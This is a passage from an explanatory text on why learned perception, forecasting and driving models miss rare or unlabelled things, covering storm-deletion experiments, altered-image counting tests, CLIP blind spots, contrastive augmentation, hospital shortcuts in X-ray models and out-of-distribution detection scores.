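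The results for single basins are the best evidence against the pessimistic conclusion from the two-input example. Networks trained without strong storms in the Western Pacific still forecast that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and did about as well as the fully trained networks on three of them. They had evidently learned something from storms in other oceans, even though location is implicit in their input. Cyclones outside the tropics gave them no useful help, although these reach the same low pressures and stayed in all the training sets. To help, the training data had to contain events that work in the same way as the missing ones. Cyclones outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water, so the relation between pressure and wind differs.

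In a real tropical cyclone, the pressure gradient balances the forces on the rotating air. Near the storm's centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the networks had trained on strong storms, so the success of some networks does not show that they had learned the physics. Sun and colleagues infer that the absence of comparable storms explains the failure better than a lack of physical consistency does, and that enforcing the balance might not help.

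The experiment covers one network and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other learned weather models to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way, but testing this by retraining larger models many times would have required too much computation. The experiment also concerns forecasting rather than perception. FourCastNet receives the whole state of the atmosphere and has no labels to choose from, whereas a car's perception model has to identify what is there from pixels. A comparable experiment on perception would remove, say, every wheelchair user from a driving dataset, match the control set for size, and then measure detection of wheelchair users.

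Newer weather models do well on real cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three of them on 178 storms. One of the three, FGN, predicted storm tracks better than the physics-based ensemble IFS-ENS for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms retained for 2025, and also located strong winds and low pressure better. These results count against any claim that learned models are generally poor at dangerous weather, but they don't contradict the deletion experiment. Nobody removed strong storms from these models' training data, and FourCastNet could also forecast Category 5 storms when its data included comparable ones.

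### How often a concept appears

In vision, researchers rarely delete a category and retrain, but they can count how often it appears. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did this for about 4,000 concepts in five collections of captioned images. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models on recognising, retrieving or generating images of those concepts. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency:

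performance ≈ a + b log₁₀(number of examples).

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore brings the same gain. If that gain is ten percentage points, a concept with 100 pictures needs 900 more to achieve it, while one with a million needs nine million more.

The trend held after controlling for how closely the test images resembled the training images, which weakens the explanation that models just do well on near copies. Rare concepts may still be harder for other reasons, such as being difficult to tell apart, so the curve does not show what effect adding pictures of one concept would have.

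The curve does show why indiscriminate collection is a poor way to get examples of rare things. If loose wheels appear in 100 pictures out of 400 million, a collection with the same mix would need 40 billion pictures to contain 10,000 of them. Somebody who knew that loose wheels mattered could simply photograph the other 9,900. But learning from raw data was appealing because nobody would have to know beforehand which things mattered.

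### The familiar answer instead of the picture

Training data can also have gaps for common objects. Almost every photograph of a dog shows all or part of a four-legged animal, so a model can learn to give the number of legs by recognising the dog instead of counting. Both methods give the same answer, as with the obstacle and the brake lights, until someone edits the picture to change the number of legs.

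In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to images of 91 kinds of animal, changed logos and flags, and altered chessboards and other familiar patterns. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered images. On altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent across seven tasks, and about three quarters of all their answers matched the familiar version. The average overstates their performance because one task consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Accuracy averaged about 11 per cent on the other six tasks and was only 2.12 per cent on the animals.

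To check whether poor vision explained the errors, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from the models' vision encoders, which process the image before the language part answers. The classifier counted legs with 95.26 per cent accuracy, so the encoders had captured the extra leg and the models discarded that information when answering. Removing the background more than doubled the models' average accuracy, to 38.14 per cent, which suggests that surroundings also push models towards the familiar answer.

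Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, applied the same idea to newer models with a cleaner design. They made 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and mostly kept the numbers small so that counting would be easy. People chose the right answer from four options for 98.9 per cent of the ordinary images and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6 per cent on the ordinary images and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9 per cent, but 47.5 per cent on altered ones. Of the scores that Alzahrani and colleagues highlight, the best on altered images came from two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1 per cent.

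When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual number 77 per cent of the time. If they had just been bad at counting, their errors would have been more varied. Replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were reacting to what they recognised in the picture. They were much more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. The equivalent for a driving system would be failing to notice a missing manhole cover, though nobody has shown that driving systems make this mistake.

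The main scores come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Turning it on for four open-weight models raised their average on altered images by only 3.8 points. Warning models that some images were digitally altered raised the overall average by 4.3 points. The two proprietary models might gain more from reasoning than the open ones did.

Other scores from 2026 vary widely. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a fall from 78.3 to 46.7 per cent for GPT-5 when its test images contradict expectations, and from 70.7 to 46.6 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the test by Vo and colleagues, the Chinese company ByteDance gives these figures in *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026):

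| Model | Score on altered images |
|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% |

A developer reported these figures for its own models and its competitors', and all of the companies have since released newer models. The figures still show that the bias is not a fixed property of learned vision. ByteDance's models could have improved because they detect visual details more accurately, or because their training included similarly altered images. A high score on a public test is consistent with both explanations, but testing the models on a new set of alterations could distinguish them.

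### Gates, chains and school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, issued two recalls in 2025 to address gaps in its cars' behaviour. In May, it recalled 1,212 vehicles because earlier versions of their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had opened an investigation into such collisions a year earlier. Waymo reported sixteen between 2022 and 2024, with no injuries, and had already updated the fleet when it filed the recall. In December, it recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, and it again updated the software.

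These cases look like the chain in the two-input example, but the filings do not list missing training data as the cause. If the updates worked, the sensors must already have been supplying enough information. A network might have failed to detect the chain, or detected it but given it too little confidence. A car might have recognised the school bus and then applied a bad rule about when to move off. School buses are also common on American roads, so a shortage of examples is not the obvious explanation for the school bus case.

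The recalls show that a system with years of road experience can have gaps that ordinary drivers would notice at once. They also weaken one advantage claimed for hand-designed models, that engineers can fix a flaw once they know about it. After Tempe, Uber could add a rule for people crossing mid-block, but Waymo also changed its software after its failures came to light. Outsiders can't compare the two repairs without knowing what Waymo changed and whether the new version made anything else worse.

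### Whether more data closes the gaps

Supporters of learning reply that these gaps are temporary. Larger fleets record more rare events, larger datasets contain more rare objects, and larger models learn more from both. If an event happens once in ten million miles, a fleet that drives a hundred million miles will probably record it about ten times.

Some gaps have closed. Vo and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found an accuracy of 58.07 per cent on simple visual tasks, such as judging whether two lines cross. ByteDance now reports 98.6 per cent for Seed2.0 Pro and 97.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on the benchmark from that line of work. Such tasks are well suited to learning because a program can draw any number of lines and compute whether they cross.

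Evidence on model size alone is less clear. Vo and colleagues found that larger models in two families tended to be more biased towards the familiar answer than smaller ones. In the newer study by Alzahrani and colleagues, accuracy on altered images rose with size in all but one open-weight family. This supports the argument that scale helps, but even the best models scored far lower on altered images than on ordinary ones. Training a larger model on the same kind of pictures still does little to reward counting a dog's legs.

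For rare events, the argument depends on how many different kinds there are. The statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the probability that the next event is of a new kind. If a fleet has recorded N unusual events, and n₁ kinds have appeared exactly once, that probability is about n₁/N. With a million events and 2,000 kinds seen once, it is 0.2 per cent.

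More driving lowers that figure, but perhaps slowly. If the frequency of the k-th most common kind of event is proportional to 1/k², the chance of meeting a new kind falls in proportion to 1/√N, so the fleet needs a hundred times as much data to cut that chance to a tenth. If the frequency is proportional to 1/k¹·⁵, the fleet needs a thousand times as much. The estimate also assumes that roads stay the same and that someone notices each unusual event and sorts it correctly.

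Models can handle some new kinds of events, since networks have forecast strong storms in one ocean after learning from storms in another. Broader data helps most when it covers the mechanism behind an event, even if the event itself is missing. But engineers may not know which mechanism matters until the model fails. Deep winter lows over the North Atlantic might have seemed good preparation for hurricanes before the experiment showed otherwise.

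A common remedy for scarcity is to give rare examples more weight in the loss. Sun and colleagues note that this cannot help with events absent from the data, because a gradient of zero stays zero at any weight. Someone has to produce the missing examples. This is easy for the leg-counting problem, since image editors can add or remove legs and a person can check the results, but much harder for storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their weather model, the altered storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar storms starting from four other hurricanes and suggest using them as training data, among other uses. But no one has observed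 these storms, so a network trained on them would also learn any mistakes the weather model makes about extreme conditions.

Driving has the same difficulty. Staging unusual events on real roads is often dangerous or infeasible (Bogdoll, 2025, *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*). Growing fleets will record more near misses, and once engineers find an anomaly, they can train a model on it, and the event then stops being an anomaly for that model. Bogdoll uses a simulator for events that are too dangerous to stage or wait for. His scenarios follow a classification of anomalies from earlier research, set out in an ontology that people wrote. A network that learns about rare events from such scenarios can therefore inherit the ontology's gaps, even if it learned everything else from raw data.

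## How labels and training objectives bring designers' categories back

People's categories can enter a learned model through a simulator's ontology, but they more commonly enter through labels. For years, researchers have trained and compared vision networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As Mori and colleagues describe, ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English words that groups synonyms and records how concepts relate. WordNet covers English vocabulary, and its compilers had no reason to consider which distinctions matter on a road. The best-known version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog but no general class for people. Its class for car wheels covers both a wheel on a car and a wheel lying in the road.

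A network that learns from such labels gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Its loss for one image is −log pᵧ, where pᵧ is the probability of the labelled class y. The gradient for the score of class k is

∂L/∂sₖ = pₖ − 1 if k is the labelled class, and pₖ otherwise.

If the network gives a mounted wheel and a loose one the same probabilities, this gradient is the same for both, so the label does not train the network to tell them apart. The network may still learn features that differ between the two, but only because those features help it recognise wheels.

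This loss also doesn't depend on which classes the network confuses, even though mistaking a person for a pole is more dangerous than mistaking a tree for one. If a network gives "pole" a probability of 0.8 and the right class 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 whether the right class is "tree" or "person". Researchers have proposed losses that depend on how bad each confusion is, but somebody has to make that judgment.

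### What training strengthens and what it suppresses

Labels also affect how well a network represents properties they don't describe. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard networks to name one of the three properties, froze the weights, and trained a new layer to read each property from the features. Even before training, all three properties could be read well above chance, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. Training made the target property easier to read, unless accuracy was already at its maximum. The other two became harder to read than before training, but accuracy stayed above chance.

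Training can suppress even properties that help predict the label, so the suppression may not be harmless. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and in one network shape became harder to decode than it had been before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the networks favoured shape. In each case, they favoured the property that had been easier to decode before training.

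A less reliable signal can even displace a more reliable one. In another experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs. Half carried an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and half carried a difficult one of the exclusive-or type, like the earlier example in which the answer depends on whether two inputs differ. The difficult feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80 per cent of the time.

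The gradient formula helps to explain why. No single input of an exclusive-or feature correlates with the label, so the weights on those inputs get almost no gradient until the network happens to combine the inputs usefully. The easy feature reduces the error from the first step, which shrinks the gradients for the weights on other features.

These were small networks trained on artificial data, with only 256 examples in the last experiment, and with more data they might have learned to use the difficult feature. The suppression was also incomplete, since Hermann and Lampinen could still recover single inputs from a useless feature with about 80 per cent accuracy, although complicated combinations of inputs were hard to recover. Still, a similar problem could arise in end-to-end driving. A pedestrian's position at the kerb is easier to extract from an image than the direction of her gaze.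 If position predicts fairly well whether she will step out, a network may never learn to use her gaze, even if gaze predicts it better.

### Choosing what a model should ignore

Removing the labels doesn't remove the designers' choices. In contrastive training, a network learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe an influential version called SimCLR. It makes two copies of every photograph in a batch, and crops, recolours and blurs each copy at random. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, z, and for every copy it has to pick out the partner from all the others. With 4,096 photographs in a batch, there are 8,191 candidates. The loss for copy i with partner j is

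L = −log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)],

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. The sum runs over every copy except i, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

Suppose one copy shows a red car, its partner shows the same car recoloured green, and the only other candidate is a different red car. If the network's features depend heavily on colour, the first copy's similarity might be 0.6 with its partner and 0.7 with the other car. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 1.31. If the features ignore colour and the similarity with the partner rises to 0.9 while the other stays at 0.7, the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore pushes the network to ignore any property that the alterations change.

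Chen and colleagues varied colour because two crops from one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about objects. As they raised the strength of the colour changes from an eighth of the standard setting to the full setting, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6 to 63.2 per cent. In networks that learned from labels, the same change lowered accuracy slightly, from 77.0 to 75.7 per cent. The designers kept the network from matching crops by colour alone, but this weakened a signal that some tasks need. A driving network that learned to ignore colour would have to tell a red traffic light from a green one by the position of the lit lamp.

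Chen and colleagues measured how much information disappears by training small classifiers to detect which alteration an image had undergone. They compared features from before and after the network's final stage, which SimCLR uses only in training.

| What the classifier had to tell | Guessing | Before the final stage | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
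| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Rotation vanished almost completely in the final stage, as expected from the loss. Discarding that stage saves much of the information, but the remaining features can get worse too. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, added rotation to the alterations used in a similar method. Accuracy at telling four orientations apart fell from 61.1 to 43.3 per cent in the features that developers would keep, and accuracy at recognising objects fell from 81.0 to 79.4 per cent.

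The evidence on colour is less consistent. The first row of the table is weak evidence, because a network can register that an image has colour without registering which colour. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) finds that images reconstructed from the deeper layers of a later SimCLR network have less saturated colour. But *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) concludes that contrastive features rely more on colour, and contain less information about shape, than features learned from labels. *Feature Dropout* (2022) adds that developers who wanted a network to ignore hue could convert every image to greyscale. They rarely do, because many tasks, such as identifying birds, need colour.

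Part of the disagreement may come from what "colour" means. Recolouring usually shifts a whole image at once, so the contrast between a bird's red breast and brown back can survive even though the exact shades change. So training on recoloured images probably weakens some uses of colour without making a network colour-blind.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a fix. Their network learns several sets of features at once, and each set can keep information about one alteration while ignoring the others. When the alterations included rotation, this version scored 65.2 per cent on orientation and 80.2 per cent on objects. On a test with 1,010 species, a version that kept information about both colour and rotation raised accuracy from 36.2 to 44.0 per cent. However, people still chose the alterations, and the method explicitly protects only information about the properties those alterations change.

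### Pictures that CLIP encodes alike

CLIP, the network that matches images with words, uses a similar loss but pairs each image with its caption. Captions are a much richer source of categories than 1,000 labels, but they also leave things out. If people caption two photographs "a dog on the grass", the loss does not reward the network for registering that one dog faces left and the other right.

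Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for differences that CLIP misses by comparing it with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without text. In two large photograph collections, they looked for pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP's features but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. They inspected these "CLIP-blind pairs" and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as which way a dog is facing.

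People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Models earned credit for a pair of questions only if they answered both correctly, so guessing would score 25 per cent. People would score about 92 per cent on this stricter measure if their errors were independent. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP's image encoder, scored 24.7 per cent. Only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing among the models in the main test, and Tong and colleagues report that even GPT-4V scored more than 50 points below people.

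Larger versions of CLIP didn't solve the problem. The researchers sorted the differences into nine patterns and had CLIP-type models match pairs of images with pairs of descriptions.

| Model | Parameters | Average | Orientation | Colour and appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 0.43 billion | 19.3% | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-SO-14 | 0.88 billion | 37.8% | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| DFN ViT-H-14 | 0.99 billion | 39.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% |
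| EVA02 ViT-bigE-14+ | 5.04 billion | 33.3% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so a single pair changes a pattern's score by 6.7 points and small differences mean little. The gap between colour and orientation is too large to dismiss for that reason. It may exist because people writing captions often mention that a car is red but seldom which way it points.

LLaVA-1.5 and another model that uses CLIP tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This would be expected if the encoder loses the information, although nine patterns are few for a correlation. When Tong and colleagues interleaved DINOv2's features with CLIP's in the original LLaVA, the model's score rose from 5.5 to 16.7 per cent, and it followed instructions as well as before. The same change raised LLaVA-1.5's score by only 3.3 points.

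The search method can't measure how common such blind spots are, because it selects for CLIP's failures. It also can't find a difference that both networks miss, since DINOv2 serves as the reference. Not every failure of this kind starts in the encoder. In the leg-counting experiments by Vo and colleagues, the encoders had captured the extra leg, but the models still gave the usual number.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* that the weakness persists in CLIP and in the models that use it. Their refinement of CLIP scored 24.2 per cent on CLIP-blind pairs, compared with 19.0 for a rival method. They acknowledge that training CLIP with feedback from image generators works better for fine detail. When they put their refined encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model, results on eight benchmarks showed no net change.

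Developers can also do without CLIP. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models from scratch in several ways, using the same total computation for each. An encoder trained only alongside the language model did as well as encoders that had first gone through CLIP-style or other training. The paper reports that Kimi K3, a leading open model, also skips that earlier training. Removing the separate encoder altogether made the models worse at answering questions about images.

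This removes one human-designed objective, but text is still the target. In these experiments, the loss applies only to words, and another vision-language model wrote the captions for the joint training. A visual difference affects the weights only if it helps predict some word, so the trained model may also miss anything the captioning model overlooked. The two kinds of encoder have equal average scores over 16 benchmarks, but they may still have different blind spots.

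### A pneumonia detector and its hospitals

In the examples so far, the objective did not reward the network for keeping a signal. An objective can also reward the use of a signal that the designers would have rejected. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

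A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two systems combined. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. The combined score is higher than either separate score because the network can improve its ranking by recognising which system an X-ray came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861, because about 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of the other X-rays came from the NIH. When a score has only two values, the AUC is the average of those two shares.

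Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from both systems. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were strong clues, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the system.

To test whether this affected the diagnosis, the researchers drew sets of 10,000 patients from each system. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent and changed only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

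| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on hospitals they had trained on, but they did not improve in Indiana. They may have become worse there, but this is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

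Part of the difference between the hospitals came from the labels. At Mount Sinai, a program read the radiologists' reports and marked an X-ray as positive even when the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The other two datasets used stricter rules. The label "pneumonia" therefore stood for two somewhat different categories, and a network could reduce its loss by learning which category each hospital used.

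Other medical datasets have similar problems. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* warns that many COVID-19 detectors used comparison images from children aged one to five. A network could separate the COVID-19 images from the comparison images by telling adults from children.

The hospital signal gains weight in the same way as the signals in the studies of race and retinas, since gradient descent works the same way on a shadow on the lung and a metal token. But people call a signal a discovery if it keeps predicting the answer where they mean to use the model, and a shortcut if it doesn't. The same signal can be both, depending on the model's use. Knowing which hospital took an X-ray would help an official forecast demand for beds in those hospitals, but it doesn't help a doctor in Indiana.

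Tests at new hospitals catch many shortcuts, but some signals would pass them and still be of little use. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that relies on the tube might do well in every hospital yet miss untreated patients. To reject the tube as a signal, somebody has to know the difference between a disease and its treatment, which neither the images nor the labels supply.

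### Detection with words instead of a list

Open-vocabulary detectors, such as the GroundingDINO model in the MITRE system described earlier, let a user name what to look for. In the simplest design, one network encodes each region of the image, another encodes the user's phrase, and the detector reports a region if the two encodings are similar enough. A safety engineer can type "wheel lying in the road" without collecting new labels or retraining the detector. This improves on a fixed list for the missing categories that people can name.

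Somebody still has to think of the phrase before the car encounters the object, so Cromwell's rule applies to the list of phrases as it did to the list of classes. The model's features must also capture the distinction the phrase makes. In their matching test, Tong and colleagues gave CLIP-type models both the pictures and the words, but no model matched more than 26.7 per cent of the orientation pairs, even though "left" and "right" are common English words. They also cite research that found CLIP treats text as an unordered collection of words. Such a model would have trouble telling "a car without a wheel" from "a wheel without a car".

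Objects without a common name are even harder to detect. Suppose a detector reports any region that scores above 0.30 for some label, and a crumpled piece of machinery covered in torn plastic is lying in the lane. The machinery might score 0.22 for "plastic bag", 0.20 for "car part" and 0.15 for "rock", so the detector reports nothing. This is worse than reporting the wrong name, because the car may drive on. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would detect the machinery, but it would also produce many false detections from shadows and patches of repaired tarmac.

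Adding the word "obstacle" may not help much. People who write captions tend to name a thing if they can, so few training pictures of fallen ladders or mattresses have the caption "obstacle". The word also describes an object's relation to a driver's path, so a mattress in a shop is not an obstacle.

Researchers could test this properly by photographing objects that have no common name on roads and measuring how often a detector misses them. Psychologists use similar objects to study how children learn words. The test should include familiar objects of the same size and contrast for comparison, since small dark objects are hard to detect whatever they are called. It should also include an occupancy network, which doesn't need object names.

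### Driving without intermediate categories

End-to-end driving goes further, because the network doesn't have to name anything. Waymo's research model EMMA, presented in 2024, builds on Google's Gemini. It takes in camera images, the car's recent movement and a route instruction, and outputs the car's next positions as text. The only label it strictly needs is the path the recorded car took.

That path is still a label, and it contains little information about the scene. If a recording gives the car's position four times a second for five seconds, the label is 20 positions, or 40 numbers, while the cameras supply millions. An object influences those numbers only if the driver reacted to it. If a driver passes a loose wheel on the hard shoulder without slowing down, training on the recording does not teach the network to represent the wheel, and even a thousand such recordings would not prepare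 it for a wheel in the lane.

EMMA's developers put some categories back by having the model describe the critical objects and choose a general manoeuvre before it wrote the path. They reported that this improved its planning by 6.7 per cent, and that training it to detect objects and map the road as well as plan improved all three tasks. In 2025, Nvidia reported that Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes out reasons for a manoeuvre, planned up to 12 per cent more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only the path. These figures come from the models' own developers and measure the quality of the planned paths, not how many kinds of object the models missed.

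The model Waymo described in December 2025 for its taxis again combined learned features with explicit objects and road layouts. Besides helping accuracy, such outputs let engineers check a planned path against a list of objects before the car follows it, and replay a scene in a simulator with a pedestrian moved or removed. After a crash like the one in Tempe, investigators can see which objects the software had identified. A path alone doesn't show whether a car slowed for a child or for the brake lights ahead.

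How much this restores the old blind spots depends on how the parts connect. If the planner receives only the list of objects, it can't respond to anything missing from the list, even if earlier layers detected it. If the planner also receives the learned features, it can still use information that the list omits, but the list becomes a less reliable guide to what the planner is doing. The car may brake for something that isn't on the list, or list a pedestrian and plan a path that doesn't account for her.

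## Whether a model can tell that it is missing something

A blind spot is less dangerous if the system warns that its model doesn't fit, because the car can then slow down or hand over control. In the three-class example of the loose wheel, the poor fit didn't show in the posterior, only in p(o), the overall probability of the reading. Hand-designed tracking software often includes a check of this kind, and researchers have proposed several for learned models.

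### Comparing predictions with readings

A Kalman filter is a standard hand-designed method for tracking a moving object. It predicts the next reading, compares the prediction with what the sensor returns, and corrects its estimate. Engineers call the difference between prediction and reading the innovation, ν. The filter also computes the covariance it expects the innovation to have, S, from the uncertainty of its own estimate and the noise of the sensor. The innovation test then uses

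d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν.

For a position with two independent errors, d² is the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its expected variance. If the model is right and the errors are Gaussian, d² has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The chance that d² exceeds a value t is then e^(−t/2), so under a correct model it exceeds −2 ln 0.05 ≈ 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose the filter is tracking a pedestrian and predicts errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m along the road and 0.4 m across it.

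| Error along the road | Error across the road | d² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 1.44 + 1.00 = 2.44 | Passes |
| 0.6 m | 1.2 m | 1.44 + 9.00 = 10.44 | Fails |

A correct model would produce a d² of 10.44 or more only about once in 185 readings. But at ten readings a second, a correct model fails the 5.99 test every two seconds on average. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by adding up d² over many readings. If the model is correct, the sum over 50 readings should average 100 and exceed 124 only 5 per cent of the time. If the real errors are 20 per cent larger than the filter expects, the sum averages 144, even though only about one reading in eight fails the 5.99 test.

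A failed test doesn't show what caused the failure. The pedestrian may have turned, the reading may belong to someone else, or the sensor may be faulty. Many trackers also use the test as a gate and ignore any reading that fails it. If the reading was correct and the model was wrong, the tracker discards the evidence of the model's error.

The test can also miss a problem. Engineers tired of false alarms may raise the noise setting, and if the expected standard deviations double, the failing reading's d² drops from 10.44 to 2.61 and passes. A lower limit on the sum of d² would expose this, because the sum over 50 readings would average 25 instead of 100. But a team that chose the high setting on purpose is unlikely to enforce a lower limit.

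A missing cause is harder to detect when its effects resemble those of a cause the model includes. Suppose a parked car's position sensor drifts by 2 cm with every reading. The filter models motion but not sensor drift, and it moves its estimate by a fifth of each innovation. Each innovation is then 2 cm plus four fifths of the previous one, which settles at 10 cm. If the expected standard deviation of the innovation is 50 cm, d² is 0.04, far below the one-dimensional threshold of 3.84. After 100 readings, the filter's estimate is about 1.9 m from the car's true position, and no reading has failed the test.

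### Scores for unfamiliar images

A classifier that only assigns labels makes no prediction of the next reading, so it has no innovation to test. It turns its scores s into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Because of the division, the probabilities add up to 100 per cent for any input, including pure noise. The simplest warning is the maximum softmax probability,

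MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ,

which flags an image as unfamiliar if even the most probable class falls below some threshold. This overlooks a lot. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and so do scores of 12, 11 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between them.

The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(sₖ/T),

where T is a temperature, often set to 1. The two sets of scores above have energies of −2.4 and −12.4, and the higher energy counts as less familiar. However, the usual training loss, −log pᵧ, also depends only on differences between scores. It never directly rewards a network for giving familiar images a high overall level, so nothing guarantees that the energy score will separate them from unfamiliar ones.

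A third score uses the features that the network computes just before its class scores. If e(x) is the list of features for an image, μ_c is the average list for class c and Σ is the features' covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

This is the same calculation as in the innovation test. But the filter measures an error in metres, while the Mahalanobis distance depends on features that training selected to distinguish the known classes.

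Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because training had never required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

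To find out how much of this any feature-based score could fix, the researchers trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on difficult datasets. With the features of a very large version of DINOv2, it still fell more than 5 per cent short of the possible AUC. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others.

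Scores based on class probabilities have a different weakness. They measure doubt about which label applies, so a familiar photograph of both a desk and a keyboard can produce a lot of doubt, while an unfamiliar object can produce very little. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

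Li and colleagues conclude that methods based on distance in feature space or doubt about a label measure the wrong thing, since neither tells us whether an input comes from a different distribution. A defender could reply that a car only needs to detect when its answer is likely to be wrong, because many unfamiliar scenes are harmless. Li and colleagues partly agree, saying that a model should often cope with noisy images or images from a new hospital instead of flagging them. But the scores still fail when a network gives a wrong label confidently, as it can with an object whose features match a known class.

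### Training with examples of the unknown

Showing a network some unfamiliar things during training does not guarantee that it will recognize others as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the third class, but it did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. The hand-designed "something else" class had the same difficulty. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect representative examples in fields such as autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar things are different each time.

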